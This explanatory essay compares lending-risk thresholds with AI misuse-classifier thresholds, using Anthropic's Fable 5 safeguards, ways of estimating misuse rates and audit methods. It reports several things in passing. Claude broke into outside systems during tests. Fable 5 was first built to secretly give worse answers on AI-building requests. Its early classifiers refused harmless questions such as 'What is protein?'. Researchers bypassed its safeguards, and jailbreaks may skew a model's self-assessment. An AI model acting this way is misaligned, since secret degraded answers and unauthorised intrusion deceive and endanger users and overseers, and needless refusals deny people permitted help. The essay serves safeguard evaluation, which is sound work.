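If problem loans appear about four years after a burst of lending, a lender or regulator that waits for them will act too late. One remedy is to make banks set money aside while lending is growing, as Spain did in 2000 with its "dynamic provision". Suppose a bank loses an average of 1% of its loans a year. In a good year with losses of 0.4%, it adds the other 0.6% to a reserve. In a recession with losses of 2.5%, it takes 1.5% out. Its accounts show a cost of 1% in both years.

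Accountants complained that this made banks' costs look too flat over the cycle. Jiménez and Saurina proposed a version in which total costs are still higher in recessions, but banks also set aside significant amounts when their lending standards are loosest. Banks then bear the cost at about the time they take on the risk, instead of years later.

Basel III's countercyclical capital buffer applies the same idea to capital. National regulators can raise the buffer when credit is growing unusually fast, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and release it in a downturn. Credit growth is a reasonable trigger because, as the Barcelona research centre CREI notes, banking crises tend to follow periods of very strong growth in private credit.

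Unlike FICO's stress limit, provisions and buffers don't determine which borrowers a bank refuses. They help the bank survive losses on loans it should not have made. They may discourage some loose lending by making growth more expensive, but a bank that expects large profits can pay the extra cost. Spain had a severe banking crisis after 2008 despite its provisions, which were too small for a crash of that size but may still have reduced the damage.

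### Firm and contested findings

The evidence that lenders loosen their standards late in a boom is good, because studies of Spain, Italy and the US reached similar conclusions using different measures. The reason is less certain, and forgetting is only one possible explanation. Italian banks clearly cut lending by more than the change in default risk justified, at least at one rating boundary. The evidence that US mortgage lenders also tightened too much is weaker, because nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

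Researchers also agree that the default rate at a given credit score can change quickly, but not on how much of the change before 2007 came from securitisation and how much from the economy. It is still a hypothesis that scoring systems helped cause a squeeze on small firms.

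## How thresholds are set on deployed misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers have a much shorter history than lending decisions, for which economists have decades of loan records. The fullest public account of how a company adjusted its classifiers comes from Anthropic, which changed the safeguards on its Fable models several times between June and September 2026. Because Anthropic sells these models, its account is better evidence of what it did and the reasons it gave than of how well the changes worked.

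### The path of a request

A probe, which is a very small classifier, screens every exchange with Fable 5. It reads the model's internal activity instead of the text, and it adds little computation because the model has already computed its inputs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the probe passes suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from both stages determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

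When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal and the reason for it by default, but they can opt for an automatic fallback. A false positive therefore gives an app user a somewhat worse answer but may stop a developer's program altogether.

Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic to models of this class so that it can later check for attacks spread over many requests and for false positives.

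The classifiers also run throughout a conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, where a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Longer tasks give a classifier more chances both to catch misuse and to raise a false alarm. If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would interrupt about 3% of harmless tasks lasting 27 turns and 26% of those lasting 300.

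### Choosing the two thresholds

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic set the thresholds on an earlier two-stage system that guarded Claude Opus 4 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Constitutional classifiers are named after the "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic uses to produce training examples.

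They chose the second-stage threshold using ordinary traffic. They ran the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 0.1%.

They set the threshold for the first stage using harmful examples instead, so that it would flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. At that threshold, about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage.

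The first stage can flag 10% of traffic because a false positive there only leads to some extra computing. Its model costs about a third as much to run per exchange as the second-stage model but handles ten times as many exchanges, so it accounts for about 77% of the total cost. Doubling the share of traffic sent to the second stage to 20% would raise the total cost by only about 23%.

The first stage needs this tight setting because exchanges it misses never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second would catch 90% on its own, together they catch between 85% and 90%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

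The 0.1% limit applies to all WildChat conversations, including any harmful ones, so it is not strictly a limit on false positives. The difference is small when harmful conversations are very rare. Because the dataset is fixed, a surge of misuse neither loosens the threshold, as it would under a quota, nor tightens it.

### When the sample does not match the traffic

In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a linear probe also exceeded its 5% false-positive limit on real users' prompts, as the jailbreak detector MTK did. With its threshold set on the same curated sample, the probe flagged about 20% of harmless real-user prompts on Llama-2. Anthropic's newer system uses this type of detector for its first stage.

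The curated sample had only 200 prompts, so a 5% false-positive limit put the threshold near the tenth-highest score. Sampling error alone could easily explain a true rate of 3% or 7%, but not 20%. Most of the excess must come from differences between curated instructions and what people type.

Google's researchers found a related problem in their work on production probes for Gemini. Probes that worked on short inputs did worse on long ones.

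WildChat is a better choice than a curated set because its conversations are real. But they are chatbot conversations from 2024, and people also use Fable 5 for long coding tasks. A threshold that flags 0.1% of chatbot conversations could flag a much larger share of requests from someone who debugs network software all day.

Some detectors score a prompt by comparing it with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts, so changing the examples changes the scores. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious examples with ones that resembled a particular attack, then reset the threshold. They found that this could improve detection of one family of attacks while worsening detection of others. A developer who updates a classifier after a reported attack should therefore retest it on all the attacks it used to catch.

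### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which classifiers score live traffic without affecting users.

The 2025 system used one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the reply, so attackers could disguise a reply to look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt-only classifier with one that also reads the reply in context, and tested it without the reply-only classifier. They compared the old and new designs at the same threshold, a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one.

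The rate of serious vulnerabilities roughly halved without a higher refusal rate, which suggests a better classifier rather than a tighter threshold. But the numbers are small, and if the two designs were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic then added newer underlying models, probes and a first stage that needs little compute. In the final system, the second stage combines a probe with a language-model classifier, because the two detect partly different signs of harm. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions.

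These changes were made together, so the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is not the effect of any one of them alone. It also partly reflects the developer's choice, because a developer with a better classifier can refuse fewer harmless requests, miss fewer harmful ones, or do some of each.

Neither rate is comparable with the figure of under 5% for Fable 5, which counts sessions and covers much more than weapons. If every session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions having at least one flag would mean that about 0.26% of exchanges were flagged. The share of exchanges would be higher if flags cluster in certain sessions, as they probably do.

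### Thresholds for whole accounts

OpenAI sets thresholds for accounts as well as for single requests. Its 2025 biology safeguards had a two-stage structure similar to Anthropic's. A fast classifier picked out requests on biological topics, and a reasoning model then assessed them. Before restricting or banning a user, OpenAI combines the evidence from many such assessments and compares it with an account-level threshold.

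Counting flags across a user's requests can make it much easier to identify misusers. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of a misuser's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's, and that each sends 50 requests. The misuser gets 10 flags on average, and the ordinary user gets 0.5. If the flags are independent, a threshold of four flags per user catches 99.4% of misusers and only 0.16% of ordinary users. With this classifier, no threshold on single requests could separate the two groups nearly as well.

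But flags on the same account are not independent. A penetration tester may send suspicious-looking requests every day. If the classifier flags 20% of those requests, the account-level threshold catches 99.4% of such testers too. More evidence from the same classifier cannot correct an error it makes consistently, so these users need another way to show who they are, such as a verified-user programme. Account-level thresholds also work poorly on new accounts because they have little history, and misusers can spread their requests over several accounts.

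### Three changes that look the same to users

A developer that announces fewer blocked requests may have loosened the threshold, improved the classifier or narrowed its definition of harm. Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 count as harmful, and blocks 1,000. The table shows how each change could cut the number of blocks to 500.

| | Count as harmful | Harmful blocked | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
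|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 10 | 910 |
| Looser threshold | 100 | 75 | 25 | 425 |
| Better classifier | 100 | 90 | 10 | 410 |
| Narrower definition | 60 | 54 | 6 | 446 |

Unlike improving the classifier, loosening the threshold lets more misuse through. Under the narrower definition, the developer allows a type of request that made up 40 of the original 100. Recorded misses fall from 10 to 6 only because those 40 requests no longer count as misuse. The measured base rate also falls, from 0.1% to 0.06%, although users are behaving as before. A developer who tracks misuse over time therefore has to apply one definition throughout.

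Anthropic has published definitions of the four categories its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests. Fable 5 should block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware. It should also block "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users. It should allow "benign" uses, such as debugging. "Low-risk dual use" falls between high-risk and benign uses, and includes looking up publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.

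Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. When those models improve, some requests that used to count as high-risk become low-risk, even if Fable 5, its users and the wording of the definition stay the same.

### Fable 5 from launch to suspension

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it left a wide safety margin for cybersecurity by setting a tighter threshold, because the model was more capable. The company also said that it had put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on their precision afterwards.

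Blocking a margin of probably harmless requests offers some protection when a classifier fails. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to those requests, and not to the dangerous ones.

In biology, the main change was a broader definition of what the classifiers should catch. Earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of queries related to biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Shortly after the launch, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer.

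Though that sounds absurd as a judgement about the risk of one question, it is easier to defend as a temporary measure. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months until it had a more precise classifier. That would have kept Fable 5 from everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

Anthropic changed another safeguard on 11 June. It had designed Fable 5 to give worse answers, without telling the user, to people who wanted help building advanced AI models. After strong criticism, it replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, while it could target invisible ones more narrowly and have very few false positives. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". The switch changed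 what happens after a flag, but Anthropic's explanation suggests that telling users could also lead to more false positives.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. For Fable 5's users, this had the same effect as a threshold that blocks every request. Lenders that stopped opening new accounts in the Great Recession did much the same.

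Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Every other model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in the Amazon report, so Anthropic judged that the bypass fell within its safety margin. If that is right, the margin worked as intended. The government still considered the finding serious enough to act on.

### Return and relaxation

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a retrained classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted the higher false-positive rate in exchange for better detection of one attack. Users debugging code would have noticed no difference between the retrained classifier and a tighter threshold.

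The 99% is the true-positive rate for a single technique and doesn't measure how well the new classifier handles other attacks. This matters because Tehabsim and colleagues found trade-offs between attack families. Anthropic says government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extremely strong.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, used the constitution to produce new training data, and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now rarely cause a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

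The 85% drop in flags came mainly from narrower rules and a better classifier. The threshold may have moved too, since Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the line between allowed and blocked requests shifting towards the harmful end. The company checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't say how often it does. If the classifier still catches all the misuse it caught before, its precision has risen almost sevenfold, because it makes the same number of correct flags out of 85% fewer flags in total. If it misses more, some of the drop came from letting misuse through.

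Anthropic made all three kinds of change to its cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a narrower definition, under which anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are more often defending the software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. It also widened the safety margin, which tightens the threshold, because the model was more capable. Finally, it refined the classifier so that ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, triggers it less often.

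Together, these changes produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more blocks than on Claude Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The wider margin alone would have increased interventions, so the new definition and the better classifier must have more than offset it, but the 60% figure does not show how much each contributed. Axios also reports an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which probably reflects the August change, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

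To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model judge whether each session was purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of the defensive sessions than Fable 5's. In a separate test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught nearly every example. A strength of the traffic sample is that it comes from real users, but because a language model labeled it, the test would not reveal any errors that model shares with the classifiers.

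### What prompted each change

The table sets out the main type of each change and Anthropic's stated reason for it.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, cybersecurity | Tighter threshold | More capable model |
| 9 June, biology | Broader definition | More capable model, concern about well-resourced attackers |
| 11 June | Visible fallback | Criticism from users |
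| 12 June | Suspension | Government order after a reported bypass |
| 1 July | Retrained classifier, with more false positives | The same bypass |
| 7 August | Narrower rules and a retrained classifier | Too many false positives |
| 1 September | Narrower definition, better classifier, wider margin | Benefits to defenders, too many false positives, more capable model |

None of these explanations cites the share of requests that were harmful, or any change in it. The August announcement comes closest, referring to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. That is a reason to think some dangerous users exist, but not evidence of how many of Fable 5's requests come from them.

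In the threshold formula, a more capable model increases the harm from a false negative, and users' complaints are evidence about the harm from a false positive. The bypass showed that the true-positive rate for one kind of attack was lower than Anthropic wanted. All of these are legitimate reasons to adjust a classifier. When a much more capable model comes out, the harm from a false negative may well change by more than the base rate does, so Anthropic could have been right to concentrate on capability in June.

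Relying on these signals is riskier between launches. Wrongly blocked users notice at once and can complain or leave. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Successful misusers have no reason to report anything, so a developer who heard only from users would tend to loosen its safeguards even while misuse was rising. Banks face similar pressure to loosen, and those that eased business lending in 2025 mostly cited competition, but their bad loans eventually show up in their own accounts.

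Anthropic may track the base rate and take it into account without saying so. It already samples and labels real traffic to count false positives, and a similar sample could give a rough estimate of how common misuse is.

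## Measuring how common misuse is when most of it goes unlabelled

A developer has to measure the base rate before it can adjust its threshold to match. Lenders have a similar problem, because they only find out whether people repay if they lend to them. The lender in the first example sees a default rate of 2.3% among its borrowers, but the base rate among all applicants was 5%, because 300 of the 1,250 people it refused would also have defaulted.

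Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the same decisions that the system is meant to improve. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of pretrial release, where researchers can see whether a defendant missed a court date only if a judge released that defendant.

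### How refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method assumes that they would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with similar files. But loan officers may have refused them for reasons that the file doesn't record. Suppose loan officers approve half of the applicants who score 590, choosing those whose jobs seem secure. If 5% of the approved half default and 10% of the refused half would have, the lender will estimate a default rate of 5% for that score when the true rate is 7.5%.

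Banasik and Crook (2017), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, note that practitioners often treat the unknown outcomes of rejected applicants as a missing data problem, while many researchers treat them as a missing variable problem, where the missing variable might be the loan officer's impression of the applicant's job. The second view is more pessimistic, because reweighting the accepted applicants cannot recover a variable that nobody recorded.

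Building a model only on accepted applicants sometimes does little damage. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) compared such a model with one built on a sample of all applicants. At the lender's actual cut-off, both models classified applicants almost equally well. Models built only on the safest applicants did worse, and tests on similarly safe people overstated their performance. A statistical correction for the missing variable, based on James Heckman's work, hardly helped.

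That result is about sorting applicants, though, and a model can sort them well even when the lender has the wrong base rate. The more recent *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes a new form of reject inference and a way to evaluate scorecards. The evaluation uses prior knowledge about refused applicants in place of their missing outcomes, so it can only be as good as that knowledge. The paper tests both methods on simulations and real micro-loans.

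Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), who named the selective labels problem, found a way to address it using disagreement between decision-makers. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the most lenient judge releases some people whom stricter judges would have detained. Researchers can take that judge's releases and remove the ones an algorithm rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare how many of the remaining defendants offend or fail to appear with how many of the stricter judge's releases do.

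The method gives no information about people whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that many corrections assume every case has some chance of being labelled, which is rarely reasonable when experts agree on the obvious refusals. Without strong assumptions, researchers may have to settle for a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets only partial answers when a judge may have seen more than the records show. To give a single figure, it has to assume that this extra information doesn't matter.

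A lender can avoid all this by approving some applicants below the cut-off at random, but this is expensive. In the first example, 24% of refused applicants would default. With the earlier figures of $100 profit per repaid loan and $3,000 loss per default, 100 such loans would lose the lender about $64,000.

### Labels for requests

A developer rarely learns what happened after a request, even one it answered. Someone who asks about a software flaw may patch it, use it to attack a hospital, or do nothing. The developer therefore knows less than a lender, which sees whether its own borrowers repay.

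If an AI developer logs both blocked and allowed requests, reviewers can later read a sample of each and decide which broke its rules. The developer can check whether it was right to block a dangerous question without answering it, whereas a lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay. However, the developer's label is a reviewer's judgement of the request, not an observed harm.

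Blocking still loses some information, because it ends the conversation at the first suspicious request. If allowed, the conversation might have gone on for another 30 turns, and the user's purpose might have become clear only near the end. Reviewers therefore have less evidence about the cases that the classifier scored as most suspicious.

For some customers, the developer also keeps no logs, by agreement. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a public beta that flags misuse spread over many of these customers' requests, while the conversations stay in the customers' cloud storage. Anthropic could presumably count the flags but might not be able to draw a random sample to check them.

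### Correcting the flag rate

The quickest estimate of misuse is the share of conversations that a classifier flags. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), an epidemiology paper by Rogan and Gladen, shows that the equivalent figure for a disease, the share of people who test positive, is a bad estimate of how many are ill. The flags are a mixture of correct and false ones:

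flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

A hypothetical classifier flags 0.40% of conversations and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows how common harmful conversations would be under four false-positive rates.

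| False-positive rate | Implied prevalence | Harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 0.045% | about 450 |
| 0.38% | 0.022% | about 220 |
| 0.40% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42% | below zero, which is impossible | none |

Treating the flag rate as the misuse rate would give 4,000 harmful conversations per million. The corrected estimate, 0.022%, depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Lowering that rate by 0.02 percentage points doubles the estimate, and raising it by the same amount reduces the estimate to about zero. The estimate is much less sensitive to the true-positive rate, which would have to be 45% instead of 90% to double it.

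The negative result in the last row reflects a known weakness of the estimator. Bristol Vaccine Centre's guide warns that the estimator fails when the flag rate is below the false-positive rate, and that it needs exact error rates, which are very hard to obtain.

Accurate false-positive rates are particularly hard to obtain for misuse classifiers. A test on 10,000 harmless conversations might produce 38 false flags, but chance alone means the true rate could be between about 0.27% and 0.52%. Narrowing that to within 0.02 points of 0.38% would take roughly 360,000 harmless conversations. The developer must also be sure that those conversations are harmless. If it uses ordinary traffic and assumes that none of it is misuse, it will count every flag as false. Its estimated false-positive rate will then equal the flag rate, so it will estimate that the prevalence of misuse is zero, whatever the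 true figure.

Changes in prevalence are easier to measure than its level. If both error rates hold steady, an increase in the flag rate from 0.40% to 0.42% means that prevalence rose by about 0.022 percentage points, even if the developer doesn't know where it started. That rise could be a doubling or a 10% increase, and the developer needs to know which to set the threshold. Prevalence may not have risen at all if the false positive rate went up instead, for example because a new coding product brought in more harmless users whose work looks suspicious.

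### Using the whole score

Counting flags discards most of the information in the scores, since a conversation just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a method that uses every score and needs no new labels. It starts with a guess at the base rate and adjusts each conversation's probability of harm to fit that guess. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next guess, and the steps repeat until the guess stops changing.

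If the score has only two values, flagged and not flagged, the method converges to the Rogan-Gladen estimate. For the classifier above, with a false-positive rate of 0.38%, a first guess of 1% falls to 0.38% after one round and 0.23% after two, then settles at 0.022% after many more.

Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift uses a classifier's decisions instead of its probabilities, so the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. It measures how often the classifier confuses each class with each other class on labelled data, then calculates which mixture of classes would produce the classifier's decisions on new data. With two classes, this is the same as the Rogan-Gladen calculation. The method is more useful when there are more classes, such as fraud, malware and weapons, because it can estimate all their shares together.

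Rare classes remain hard to measure with either method. In a million conversations with about 220 harmful ones, a score that overstates the average probability of harm by 0.02 percentage points adds at least 200 cases that don't exist. A similar error in the confusion rates has the same effect on Lipton and colleagues' method. Both methods also assume label shift, so a new kind of attack that scores low will barely change the estimate.

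### Auditing a sample

Reviewers can instead read conversations and count the harmful ones. A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate but is inefficient, because at a prevalence of 0.022% reviewers would find about two harmful conversations in every 10,000 they read.

A stratified audit divides traffic by score and samples the suspicious groups much more heavily. The results below are hypothetical and cover a million conversations.

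| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful found | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 10 |
| All others | 986,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 100 |

Each group's count has to be divided by that group's sampling rate. Simply dividing the 53 harmful conversations by all 34,000 reviews would give a prevalence of 0.16%, about seven times too high, because the reviewers chose so many suspicious cases.

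The 30,000 others contained no misuse, but the group they were sampled from still could. If a share p of a group is harmful, the chance that n random samples contain no harmful case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean samples the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n. Here the bound is 3/30,000, or 0.01%, so up to about 100 conversations among 986,000 could still be harmful.

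Those possible 100 conversations affect estimates of the classifier's catch rate as well as prevalence. If none of them exist, the classifier catches 200 of 210 harmful conversations, or 95%, but if all of them do, it catches about 65%. Halving the bound would take another 30,000 reviews that find no misuse, or a thousand more hours at two minutes each.

The bound also assumes that reviewers label every conversation correctly. If they wrongly called 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 harmful, they would report about 30 false cases in the largest group. Scaled up, those errors would count as nearly 1,000 harmful conversations. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label from the largest group.

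Random sampling is a poor way to measure very rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search covered internal data rather than user traffic. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four.

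The first scan also shows that an audit covers only the records it draws from. The fourth incident's transcripts were outside the search, so no sample, however large, would have found it.

### Self-assessment

People can read only a small sample of conversations, so Anthropic has Claude make a first judgement on far more. The self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then says whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

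This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse the stored calculations, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything again. Recording refusals also separates attempted misuse from misuse that got an answer, both of which are included in the base rate in the threshold formula.

Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and the company has used it to improve its other classifiers. Clio, an earlier Anthropic tool that groups anonymised conversations by topic, also found malicious uses that searches for known types had missed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024). Both methods are broader than targeted classifiers, so a low count from a targeted classifier is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

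The number of self-assessment flags is a poor measure of prevalence, because at a 1% false-positive rate most flags are false when misuse is rare. The priority score is probably more useful, because an audit could use it to sample high-priority conversations heavily and the rest lightly.

O'Shei (2026) raises a different objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A prompt that gets Claude to help may also affect how it judges the conversation afterwards. A small separate classifier understands less context, but the attacker hasn't been talking to it. If O'Shei is right, successful jailbreaks would be overrepresented among the missed cases. An audit that sampled only what Claude flagged would miss them too, which is a reason to keep reviewing some unflagged conversations at random.

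Zhang and colleagues also report that the assessments improve as the models do. This helps catch misuse but makes trends harder to interpret. If a new model catches 90% of harmful conversations where the old one caught 78%, correct flags rise by 15% with no change in users' behaviour. To compare the two periods fairly, a developer could run the new model on a stored sample of the old conversations, if its retention rules allow.

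### Evidence from outside the platform

Developers can also look at reported attacks. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software for testing a network's defences that attackers had repurposed.

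This is good evidence that such attacks became more common, but weak evidence about the base rate on any one platform. The NCSC linked the rise to these frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers never send a request to a commercial developer's classifier. Requests made through resold access may well reach one, but under someone else's account. Ordinary use may also have grown just as fast.

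Incident counts also have a selection problem. The NCSC described current attacks of this kind as noisy and easy to detect, so victims probably notice more of them than of quieter ones. Reports can also arrive late. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that officials were still saying in early November that they had not seen exploitation rise in step with the growing number of software flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise dating back to September.

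Threat reports from developers are closer to the right population but are not samples of it. The number of cases in Anthropic's September report depends on how many investigators the company has and which cases it chooses to publish. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except one case of illicit distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). This could be because safeguards were strong, the models had been available only a short time, or misuse went undetected.

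The cases do show that the base rate depends heavily on whether a developer counts requests or accounts. A suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malware, then rewrite the malware until it went undetected. One such group can generate many requests, so the harmful share of requests could jump without any increase in the number of misusers. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests would have appeared under an innocent customer's account. A developer needs the base rate among requests to set a threshold for single requests, and the base rate among accounts to set one for bans.

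A report like the NCSC's is therefore a good reason to run a new audit quickly, but it gives no figure to put into the threshold formula.

### Reviewers whose standards drift

An audit can give the wrong trend if reviewers change what they count as harmful. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and co-authors (2018), who showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Reviewers who see serious misuse less often might similarly start to count borderline requests as harmful.

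Suppose an audit covers 200 clearly harmful conversations and 400 borderline ones, and reviewers count 10% of the borderline ones as harmful, for a total of 240 harmful conversations. Clear misuse then halves to 100, but reviewers now count 25% of the 400 borderline ones as harmful. The total is now 200, so measured misuse has fallen by 17% even though clear misuse has fallen by 50%.

Other experiments found the opposite. Wolfe and co-authors (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Reviewers who behaved this way would miss a larger share of misuse as it became rarer, so measured misuse would fall more steeply than actual misuse.

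Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they learned after each image whether they had been right, they were more reluctant to report a target if targets were rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. The study found no sign that expertise mattered, though its measure of expertise was crude.

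Misuse reviewers rarely learn whether a conversation was actually misuse, which would suggest that they drift slightly towards labelling too much as misuse. But the feedback they do get may be one-sided, because wrongly banned users appeal and successful misusers stay quiet, and this could make reviewers more cautious about calling anything harmful. A developer can't safely assume the direction of the drift, so it has to measure it. One way is to mix old conversations with agreed labels into the current queue and check whether reviewers still label them the same way.

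Training can make reviewers more willing to flag misuse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. Such training would help reviewers catch misuse, but they would also tend to raise more false alarms. If a developer introduced it halfway through the year, recorded misuse might rise even if actual misuse had not.

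A language model that judges each conversation separately should not drift in this way between updates, because earlier conversations don't affect its judgments. A new version may still judge misuse by a different standard, and testing it on the same old conversations can reveal the change.

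## When misusers respond to the threshold

The misuse rate depends partly on the threshold, because when an AI developer tightens it, some would-be misusers give up, change their approach or go elsewhere. The threshold formula leaves out this effect and takes the misuse rate as given. A lender can take a recession as given because its own cut-off has almost no effect on how many people lose their jobs.

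In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if it were nature. Crusoe behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Someone without an umbrella can use the probability of rain to decide whether to go out, because people's plans don't affect the weather. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the probability of meeting police as fixed in the same way, since police patrol more when more people speed.

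### A game between a developer and an account holder

Suppose a developer can review an account for $20, and a review always reveals misuse in time to prevent the harm. Misuse on an unreviewed account costs the developer $2,000. The account holder gains $100 from undetected misuse and loses $300 if caught. Each side chooses without knowing what the other will do.

| | Account holder misuses the model | Account holder behaves |
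|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews | Developer −$20, account holder −$300 | Developer −$20, account holder $0 |
| Developer does not review | Developer −$2,000, account holder +$100 | Both $0 |

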